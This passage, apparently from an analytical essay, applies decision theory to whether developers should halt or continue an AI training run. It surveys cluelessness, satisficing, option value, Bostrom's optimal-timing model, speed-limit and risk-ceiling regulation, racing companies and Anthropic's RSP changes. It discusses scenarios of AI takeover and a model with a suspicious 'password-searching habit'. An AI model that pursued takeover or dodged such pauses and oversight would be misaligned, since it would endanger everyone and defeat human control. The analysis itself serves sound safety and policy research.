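Elga's objection concerns how people combine choices, and answering it does not tell the developers whether to continue. They could leave L out and return to the original table. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that invisible high stakes do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes include the similar reply that a life does not become less valuable because other lives may also be at stake.

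Leaving L out works for simple cluelessness, where every member expects L to be 0. In complex cases, it means assuming that L is 0, although the developers have reasons to think it could be well above or below that. They would also have to leave L out consistently, so a company that dismisses the next century's dangers as unknowable could not cite that century's cures as a reason to continue.

A less drastic approach is to rely on patterns of action. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns tend to have better consequences, so people can follow strategies based on them. Stopping a machine when its operators no longer understand its behaviour might be such a pattern. If so, the developers could act without estimating L for this particular run. But people need to see a pattern's results before they can trust it, and Mogensen points out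 that efforts to shape the far future unfold too slowly for anyone to observe theirs.

### Settling for an acceptable result

Analysts who work on deep uncertainty, including those at RAND, often recommend *robust satisficing*, or choosing an option that does acceptably well under all the plausible assumptions. Suppose that in one possible future the world needs the system, and in another the system is a danger. Besides halting the system or allowing unrestricted use, the developers could finish it but allow only a few supervised uses.

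| Option | World needs the system | System is a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | −1,000 |
| Abandon | −1,000 | 0 |
| Finish, but restrict its use | −300 | −300 |

If the probability of danger could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the permissive rule allows all three options. Developers who can accept a loss of at most 400 would restrict the system's use.

The result depends heavily on the limit, since no option passes at 250 and all of them pass at 1,000. Mogensen and the philosopher David Thorstad have asked why people should settle for an acceptable option when they could look for the best one, and whether the rule's appeal depends on implicitly treating the scenarios as if they had probabilities. A clueless board faces a more basic difficulty, because the figures of −300 assume that the developers know roughly where restricted use would lead over the centuries. If that is as uncertain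 as everything else, the third option fails too.

### Leaving the choice to later deciders

The developers might instead pause, keep the checkpoint and leave the decision to people who know more. The option value of this pause depends on how well those people choose, perhaps decades from now, rather than on known error rates, as it did when pausing for a test.

Suppose the long-run effects of continuing are worth either +1,000 or −1,000. Let p be the probability that they are good, and let c be the probability that later deciders choose correctly, whichever is true. Ignoring the smaller payoffs, the options are worth:

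- continue now: 1,000(2p − 1)
- abandon for good: 0
- keep the option open: 1,000(p + c − 1)

Keeping the option open is better than abandoning if c is above 1 − p, and better than continuing if c is above p. If committee members' estimates of p range from 0.1 to 0.9, they all prefer to keep the option open only if c is above 0.9. When c is 0.7, the member who puts p at 0.1 expects −200 from keeping it open and would rather delete the checkpoint, while the member who puts p at 0.9 expects +600 from keeping it open but +800 from continuing now, and would rather continue.

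Whoever decides later will probably know more, but may be a government at war, a less scrupulous owner or someone who has stolen the checkpoint. A comment on the online discussion *Andreas Mogensen's “Maximal Cluelessness”* raises a similar worry that saving resources indefinitely probably makes their owner a target for groups with military and political power.

A pause also has long-run effects, such as changing which company finishes first, and nobody knows their sign either. Keeping options open therefore does not remove this cluelessness, but it shifts attention to whether the people who control the checkpoint in ten years will choose better than those who control it now. That is hard to predict too, but developers can influence it, for instance through the terms on which they hand over the checkpoint.

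### Possibilities nobody has thought of

People who decide later may also know of possibilities that no one has thought of now. Philosophers call ignorance of such possibilities *unawareness*. It goes beyond not knowing a probability, because people cannot assign a probability to a specific event they have never thought of and can only reserve some for "something else".

Suppose the developers reserve a 10% probability for outcomes they haven't listed. If the average value of those outcomes could be anywhere from −10,000 to +10,000, this entry accounts for the whole range of L.

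In 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued that unawareness leaves people who want to help everyone impartially without good grounds for ranking actions by their total consequences. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, posted the same year, argues that even Mogensen understates how uncertain we are.

Which possibilities are known depends on who has been looking. A company's safety staff search for dangers and its sales staff search for uses, so the mix of dangers and uses on its list may mostly reflect how many people it employs in each role. An optimist may therefore be wrong to expect the unknown possibilities to resemble the known ones.

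London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's principle that people's present probabilities should equal the average of those they expect to hold once they are aware of more. If developers expect new ideas to make a disaster look more likely, they should already think it more likely. If they have no such expectation, knowing only that they have missed something may give them no reason to lean towards halting or continuing. The argument is clearest for people with a single probability, since a set of probabilities has no single average.

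### When the doubt is about what is good

People who knew all the consequences could still disagree about how good they were, and one person can be torn in the same way. London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, people should expect to do better by refining their values before acting. Good's theorem gives a similar but weaker guarantee for free evidence about the world, since that evidence might be worth nothing.

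Refining values here means noticing differences between ways of carrying out an option and deciding how much those differences matter. For example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and at first think they can only divide it or fight over it. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have what they value most.

For one person, the theorem works as follows. Suppose that their best option, A, turns out to cover two ways of acting, worth u₁ and u₂. Let k be the probability that they would have acted in the first way without noticing the difference. London and Mohseni's *reflection principle* requires that

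current value of A = expected value of [k × u₁ + (1 − k) × u₂]

In other words, a person should not already expect reflection to make A look better or worse on average. London and Mohseni also assume that reflection uses up nothing of value, that k is neither 0 nor 1, and that the two ways of acting might turn out to differ in value. After reflecting, the person can choose the better one. The larger of two different numbers is greater than a weighted average of them, so reflection raises the expected value of the choice.

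Leave L aside and suppose that continuing the run is worth 25, as it is at q = 0.3. "Continuing" could mean finishing the model only for medical research or finishing it for general sale, and the developers would be equally likely to do either. They have not worked out which they value more, and they think two conclusions equally likely:

| Conclusion after reflection | Medical research only | General sale | Average | Better choice |
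|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control matters more | 65 | −15 | 25 | 65 |
| Wide access matters more | −5 | 55 | 25 | 55 |

Continuing is still worth 25 on average under both conclusions, so the example satisfies the reflection principle. But developers who have reflected will choose the better version and get 65 or 55, an average of 60, so reflection is worth 35.

Distinguishing options more finely can also resolve a conflict between values. Suppose one director values continuing at 40 and another values it at −60, while both value abandoning at 0. They then consider separately a version of the system without internet access and a version with it. The first director values these at 45 and 35, and the second at 10 and −130. Both now prefer the version without internet access to the other options, so they need not decide whose values count for more. London and Mohseni show that finding such a distinction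 is possible under mild conditions, but not that it is likely.

The gains in these examples come from being able to choose the better version. If the developers could not stop people from using a medical model for other purposes, knowing that they preferred medical use would not help them. Reflection also does not always require a pause, since the directors can talk while the run continues, as long as the run does nothing irreversible before they finish.

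The reflection principle fails if people expect their values to drift. Suppose that, after months without revenue, the developers will overrate general sale by 100 relative to the values they hold now. They will then choose general sale whatever they conclude. By their present values, that choice is worth either −15 or 55, an average of 20, so they would do better to continue at once, which is worth 25.

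London and Mohseni set such cases aside. Their theorem covers people who work out more precisely what they already care about, not people whose experiences give them new preferences. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because people whose values have drifted can feel that they have finally understood what they wanted. Developers who fear this could write down their priorities before a pause and ask for reasons before departing from them.

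Reflection also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each round loses the same amount of value, and each is worth less than the one before, people should continue until the next round is worth less than it loses. Suppose each round requires a month's pause that loses 10 units of value, and the first three rounds are worth 35, 12 and 4. The developers should pause for two months, for a net gain of 27. Assuming a constant loss is probably optimistic for a training run, though, because the month in which a rival finishes first may lose far more than all the months before it.

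## Models of how long to pause and how fast to proceed

In the examples so far, the developers have chosen only whether to pause, and each month of delay has lost a fixed amount of value. Three models published in 2026 treat the length of a pause or the speed of a technology's development as a choice, and calculate the value lost to delay. They mostly concern AI development as a whole, not a single training run.

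### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but without surgery they face a small risk every day that will eventually kill them. Some writers compare launching superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

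Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. Suppose a successful launch would end ageing and give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. They could then expect about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. Suppose also that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If x is the probability of failure, launching gives people longer lives on average if

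(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The halted-run example has the same kind of cut-off. The developers risk losing 150 to gain 100, so they should continue only if q is below 0.4. In Bostrom's model, people risk 40 years of life to gain 1,360, and the cut-off would be much lower if they had less to gain. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, for example, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%.

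### How long to wait for a safer launch

People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Suppose research lowers the probability of failure, P, by the same proportion every year, at a continuous rate r. Meanwhile, everyone has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. Bostrom's formula implies that people live longest on average if they launch as soon as P falls to

(1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + r)

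At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about rP. But 1 in 40 people would die during the year, and each would have had a 1 − P chance of surviving the launch. The gain and the loss balance, apart from a small correction for deaths that continue after a successful launch.

The table applies the formula to starting risks of 10%, 30% and 50%, the same range as q in the halted-run example.

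| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 10% | Wait from 30% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 4.5 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1 years | 5.0 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |

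Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, a year of work lowers a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, which does not make up for the deaths during that year. Very fast progress also favours an early launch because researchers soon finish most of the work. At 90% a year, they cut a 50% risk to 1% in about 20 months. The longest waits come at intermediate rates, when each year of research reduces the risk enough to justify the delay but the work takes many years.

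Bostrom then lets the rate of progress vary. He expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks and months after developers first have a system capable enough to launch, because they can study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should reach that point quickly and then, in many of his scenarios, pause for a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, they should even speed up beforehand. The plan works only if they actually pause.

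If researchers can test the system as they improve it, the best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and keep improving it if it keeps failing, with no fixed launch date. In Bostrom's example, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Researchers can use such tests to identify a terrible system, but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

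Bostrom says that none of this amounts to a policy, because real pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Chips and training methods may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

Bostrom's 97% figure depends on counting only the interests of people alive today. If each of them valued the survival of later generations as much as 14,000 more years of their own life, the highest tolerable risk would fall to 1,360/15,400, or about 9%, because a failed launch would destroy that value too. Bostrom deliberately limits his analysis to people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays can be best when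 future generations count.

As Bostrom describes it, Damon Binder's 2021 model weighs the risk of launching against the background risk to civilisation during the wait, so ordinary deaths do not count as a reason to hurry. Suppose other threats, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. If the launch risk starts at 30% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait is about 33 years in Binder's model, compared with 4.5 years in Bostrom's.

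A patient also chooses surgery for themselves, whereas a launch affects everyone, and people have different amounts to lose. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait under the formula is about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch.

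Superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. If ordinary medicine raised life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the 4.5-year wait would lengthen to about 19 years. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, but he does not estimate how likely it is.

The model also needs single numbers where the evidence gives ranges. If the starting risk could be anywhere from 10% to 50% and yearly progress anywhere from 1% to 50%, the best wait could be anywhere from zero to almost ten years. The worst-case rule does not help. For any launch date, the worst case combines the highest risk with the slowest progress. Higher risk alone would lengthen the best wait, but progress this slow makes waiting not worthwhile. People who follow the rule and must fix a date in advance would therefore launch immediately, with a 50% chance of killing everyone in the worst case.

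### Speed limits

Bostrom mostly treats humanity as a single decision-maker. In practice, companies decide how fast to go, and they may gain more from a good technology, or suffer less from a bad one, than everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask how a regulator should control such a company while both are still learning whether the technology is good.

How fast to proceed depends partly on how people learn. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) contrasts two earlier models. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model (2024), society learns about the risks as time passes, and adoption should be gradual. In Joshua Gans's model (2025), society learns by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning at once.

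One proposal is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may have scaled up the technology by each date. Below the cap, the company can go as fast or as slowly as it likes and pays no tax. As evidence comes in, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it unchanged. The right cap at each date is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows.

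Suppose the developers have finished the system from the halted-run example and are about to release it. At full scale, it is worth 100 a year if good and −150 a year if bad. At a tenth of that scale, it is worth a tenth as much. The regulator puts q at 0.3. After a year of use, the test that flags 80% of bad systems and 20% of good ones becomes available. The system then stays in use for ten more years, and nobody can scale it back down.

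| Plan | First year | Next ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale immediately | 25 | 250 | 275 |
| A tenth of full scale, then full scale only after a pass | 2.5 | 448 | 450.5 |

The regulator should therefore cap the system at a tenth of full scale for the first year, then lift the cap if the system passes the test and keep it if the test flags a problem. A company that bore only a third of the harm would want full scale from the start. It would still want to expand after a flag, because full scale would then be worth about +5 a year to the company, though about −58 to society.

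The regulator may not know how biased the company is or what it has privately learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no combination of taxes and caps has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can do no better than run the technology itself, so nobody could guarantee more than 450.5. If the company knows more, it can depart from the speed limit only by going slower. Because it is biased towards speed, it does so only when its information makes slowing down worthwhile for the company itself, and society then expects to gain at least as much.

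Taxes alone give less protection. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the worst case under a constant tax is a company that slowly grows more optimistic because no disaster has happened yet. Each month without a disaster leaves it just confident enough to pay the tax and continue, although the regulator would stop if it had the same information. A hard limit stops the company however confident it becomes.

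### Why the regulator can keep to the limit

Developers who followed the worst-case rule when searching for a hidden flaw planned to search for 12 weeks but searched for 20. A regulator who uses an adaptive speed limit has no reason to depart from the plan in this way. Other policies can have an equally good worst case at the start, but they need the same cap. For example, a regulator might pay the company for each step towards the cap, but would later want to cancel the payments because they encourage the company to expand even after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has the best worst case and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

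This consistency is possible partly because the regulator considers the worst case only for what the company knows and wants, and still uses a single probability that the technology is bad. A regulator with a range of probabilities may not know where to put the cap. In the example, a regulator that put q at 0.1 would allow full scale immediately, because even a flag would not make it want to stop.

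The argument for a speed limit also depends on nobody being able to reverse an increase in scale. If the regulator could shut the system down after a flag, it would do better to allow full scale in the first year, for a total of 495. The assumption of irreversibility fits a company that publishes its model better than one that runs it on its own machines. In their earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo have knowledge in mind, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how.

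Waiting can also give people time to make a bad technology safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit is still the best policy in that case, though the regulator has to recalculate it. They leave open where the limits for AI should be and who should set them.

### State hazard and step hazard

Going more slowly can increase risk as well as reduce it. In 2014 Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. *State hazard* comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, such as having a powerful model in use, so it builds up every month. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model, and does not depend on how long the advance takes. Suppose the present model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and moving to the next one adds 3%. Taking ten months to move instead of five raises the total risk from about 8% to about 13%, unless people use the extra time to make AI safer.

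*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) summarises a model by the economist Charles Jones (2024) in which the economy grows unusually fast while AI is switched on, but humanity faces a risk of extinction every year until it is switched off. Jones asks how long people should leave it on before shutting it off for good.

Suppose running an AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% risk of extinction each year. Being alive at today's standard of living is worth 6, on a scale where 10% more consumption adds about 0.1. In the first year, people gain 0.1 from growth and lose 0.06 from the risk. If each further 10% keeps adding 0.1, the yearly loss grows because life becomes more valuable. After 40 years life is worth 10, the gain and the loss are equal, and people shut the AI off, having accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (γ = 2 in the curve used earlier for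 prudence), they stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. The best time to stop depends heavily on how much people would value becoming richer still, and Bostrom notes that it also changes greatly if AI lowers death rates.

### Can a regulator cap both risk and delay?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines state hazard and step hazard in a model of a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capabilities research. A regulator wants to promise both a *risk ceiling*, which limits the risk of catastrophe in any month, and a *development deadline*, which limits how late any advance may come, so that a rival cannot overtake. The regulator must make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

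*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives figures for a scenario that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that AI permanently takes control. A rival would need about another year to catch up.

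Gan measures danger as a monthly rate, which can be above 1 if a catastrophe would usually happen in less than a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The minimum amount of safety research follows in a few steps:

1. Without any safety research, simply having the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to cause a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling.
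2. Reducing the hazard 57-fold means halving it about 5.84 times.
3. If all the computing power went to safety research, each halving would take about 2.94 months, so the work would take 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay.
5. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

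Meeting this minimum does not guarantee success, since the company also needs computing power to develop the final model. Gan's solution is for the company to spend 12 months using all its computing power for safety research. Its supply of computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

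| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Can it promise both? | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity | Services customers lose over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 8% | 13% |
| 1, as assumed | Yes | 8% | 4.1% |

The 8% compares with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months, although the loss averages only 13% over five years. The regulator could ask for much less if it knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes. The company would then need only seven and a half months of learning before it resumed development, and it could serve customers during development.

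The ceiling alone does not keep total risk low. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or about 77%. Gan's policy leaves a total risk of only 8% because it keeps the danger well below the ceiling most of the time. The AI Futures Project calls even its own example limit of 1% a month for each company "enormously high" and notes that American regulators allow aircraft a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

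### Judgements presented as numbers

Gan says that the scenario's figures are judgements. The AI Futures Project said it was highly uncertain and offered the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example". It also guessed that good regulation would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan assumes that such regulation would work like a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates from this that a month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this effect. The even split between state hazard and step hazard and the company's shares of computing power are also assumptions. The assumption that computing power doubles every six months has more support, because the amount used to train AI models has grown at about that rate since the early 2010s.

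Other forecasters put the full-speed risk much lower. Gan cites one group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. Gan's productivity limits stay the same at these lower risks only because the model lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the ceiling did not change, the final model's hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling instead of 57 times, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35.

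To promise both limits with Gan's policy, the regulator must also be confident that each month of ordinary safety research removes at least 5.8% of later danger. Regulators have no way to measure that reduction, and a company that wants to resume development has reason to overstate it.

If safety research is half as productive as the regulator assumed, a company that slows down just enough to stay under a risk ceiling falls 25 months behind instead of 12, so a rival may overtake it. If the regulator instead fixes how the company divides its computing power, the schedule doesn't change, but the risk may be far higher than intended. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model.

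### What drives each answer

In all three models, the main reason to delay is to give people time to learn or make repairs, and the right speed changes with the evidence. The models support halting for good only under extreme assumptions. They assume that people can at least tell a catastrophe from a success, so they cannot guide a board that is unable to judge whether even a well-controlled system would make the next few centuries better or worse.

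The models differ on when to pause. Bostrom would pause late, once developers have the final system to study, and the AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is worth most near the end. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause is best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because what researchers learn then protects against every later model. Gan also tries a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful as models improve. The best pause then begins after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27%, only slightly less than the 30% left by pausing at the start. Even in this version, waiting until the last few weeks would be a mistake, because most of the danger would come before or during the pause.

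Bostrom's answer depends most on whose losses count and how fast research reduces the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo's answer depends on which steps are irreversible and what the regulator can expect to learn. Gan's depends on the lowest productivity of safety research that a regulator has to allow for. The productivity Gan assumes equals lowering the risk by 64% a year at the usual effort, near the fast end of the table for Bostrom's model. Progress of 10% a year, which gives some of the longest waits in that table, would be about a tenth of the productivity Gan assumes and far too slow to keep both promises. Researchers could narrow this gap by testing whether safety methods developed on weaker models still work on stronger ones, and how much they reduce dangerous behaviour.

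## When several parties can continue or halt

The halted-run example has so far assumed that only its developers could finish the system. In practice, several companies may be able to build much the same system, and several people within one company may have the power to stop it. The outcome then depends on how their decisions combine as well as on how well each of them judges.

### The unilateralist's curse

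Suppose five developers could each finish the same system, and all want only what is best for the world. The system is bad, but each developer has an independent 20% chance of judging it good. The chance that at least one continues is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013 working paper, published 2016) shows that when well-meaning people can each act alone on their own judgement, somebody acts more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner valued the item more than everyone else did and so may have paid too much.

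The same arithmetic applies to halting. If the system is good and any of five reviewers can stop it, each with a 20% chance of wrongly judging it bad, there is a 67% chance that at least one will stop it.

Suppose five people each run an independent version of the test from earlier sections, which flags exactly 80% of bad systems and 20% of good ones. The table compares rules for combining their results when q is 0.3.

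| Passes needed to continue | Chance that a bad system continues | Chance that a good system stops | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 67% | 0.03% | 40 |
| Three of five | 6% | 6% | 63 |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% | 23 |
| One person decides alone | 20% | 20% | 47 |

Letting anyone continue is worse than leaving the decision to one person, even though the group has five times as much evidence. With these payoffs, giving everyone a veto is worse still. If the loss from a bad system were more than about 930 instead of 150, requiring four passes would be better than requiring three. Requiring all five would be the best rule only if the loss reached about 15,000, or 150 times the gain. These figures treat a wrong halt as final, although reviewers could often pause and test again.

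### Conformity and its drawbacks

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. They consider three ways to follow it. People can pool their evidence before anyone acts, allow for the curse in their own reasoning, or defer to the group.

Pooling evidence works best in the example, since a majority vote raises the expected value from 40 to 63. But competing companies may not want to share their test results, which can reveal trade secrets or dangerous capabilities.

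Developers can allow for the curse without communicating. A developer whose own test gives a pass can reason that its decision matters only if the other four have declined to continue. If all four saw flags, the probability that the system is bad is about 96%, even after the developer's own pass. But if all five reasoned this way and stopped, they would lose nearly every good system. The best they can do without coordinating is for each to continue with a probability of about 54% after a pass, which raises the expected value from 40 to 46. That is almost as good as one person deciding alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse does not apply to everyone who can act alone. To make this calculation, each developer must know how many others there are and how reliable their tests are, and companies working in secret may not have that information.

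Deferring to the group also holds back dissenters who are right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. A majority is less reliable when its members make the same mistakes. If all five developers relied on the same test, the chance that a bad system continues would be 20% under every rule in the table.

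### A rival who finishes the run

Unlike a reviewer with a veto, who can stop a project, a developer who abandons a run stops only that run. Suppose a less careful rival would finish the system instead. The rival's system would bring fewer benefits if it turned out good. If it turned out bad, it would do slightly less damage, because its later arrival would give people more time to prepare.

| Option | If good | If bad | Expected value | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
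|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +100 | −150 | 100 − 250q | +75 | +25 | −25 |
| Abandon, and the rival finishes | +20 | −120 | 20 − 140q | +6 | −22 | −50 |

The worst case is now −50 for abandoning and −25 for continuing, so the worst-case rule selects continuing instead of abandoning, which it selected in the original example. In the earlier example of the defensive system, the changed baseline reversed the worst-case rule's choice but did not change the ranking by expected value. Here every committee member prefers to continue, because if the system is bad, abandoning is now better than continuing by only 30, instead of 150. A member would have to put q above about 0.73 to prefer abandoning. Regret by state also favours continuing, which has a largest regret of 30, compared with 80 for abandoning.

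This is the argument "if we don't build it, someone worse will". It depends on several beliefs about the rival, and changing any one of them can restore the original verdict.

| Belief about the rival | Worst case: continue | Worst case: abandon | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will certainly finish if the developers abandon | −25 | −50 | Continue |
| It has a 40% chance of finishing | −25 | −20 | Abandon |
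| The delay cuts the loss from its system to 60 | −25 | −20 | Abandon |
| Its system has a 30% chance of being bad, whatever is true of the developers' own | −25 | −22 | Abandon |
| It will finish in any case, and the effects of both systems add up | −75 | −50 | Abandon |

The last two beliefs are easy to overlook. If the password-searching habit comes from a mistake in one company's training, a rival's system may not share it. And continuing helps only if it displaces the rival. If both companies finish, continuing adds a second dangerous system.

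Developers rarely know these things about a competitor, and under the worst-case rule this uncertainty favors continuing. If the chance that the rival finishes could be anything from 20% to 90%, the rule uses 90%, which makes abandoning worth −45. A board that wants to continue also has a motive to think badly of its competitors, and each company can believe it is the careful one.

People who favour halting can use the same table. If both companies abandoned their runs, the result would be 0. The member who puts q at 0.5 should prefer that to −25 and be willing to give up as much as 25 to secure it. If the companies cared only about the overall result and agreed that q was 0.5, each would halt once it was sure that the other would. If each also wants the profits from finishing first, it may do better by continuing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint halt. This is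 a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) makes the same comparison.

### How fast competitors race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much those profits matter. He returns to the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, this time with three identical companies that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capabilities research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and the earlier a company finishes, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize.

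Another month of delay lowers the total hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. Companies choosing a common pace should accept the delay if it lowers that total by at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. A company choosing alone accepts it only if the reduction is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the threshold for a common pace. The first term is Nr instead of r because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term, 7.5%, comes from the prize.

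| Who slows down | Capabilities research, share of computing power | Length of development | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company | 0.06%; its rivals respond with 35% | Varies | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one company achieves only 27% of the reduction that the same restraint by all three would. Adding competitors increases the risk. Two companies would use 11% of their computing power for capabilities research, with a 53% risk, while four would use 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% risk.

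If every company published its research findings immediately, no company could get ahead, and all would slow to a common pace without any agreement. Gan treats this as an ideal. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published.

Gan chose the value of κ, the strength of the prize, that makes the companies spend 50% of their computing power on capabilities research, rather than measuring it. He therefore assumed the speed of the race and calculated how strong a prize would explain it. If development at full speed took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would produce the 50% share. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, a common pace would still lower the risk to about 4%, but the prize would explain less of the difference.

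### A promise to pause

A company that expects competition to weaken its resolve can promise in advance to halt. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be. The company promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, design the tests to give early warning, and manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

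In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the argument that dangerous models at other companies would make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed for loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the second version widened this exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

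Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

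In the halted-run example, the 2023 policy matches the original table, where halting is worth 0, and the 2026 policy matches the table with the rival. The remaining promises to delay fit this reading. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all such competitors can contain catastrophic risk and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, it must publish a report explaining this, and its board and an oversight trust must approve the report.

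Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might not be able to build some of the strongest safeguards alone.

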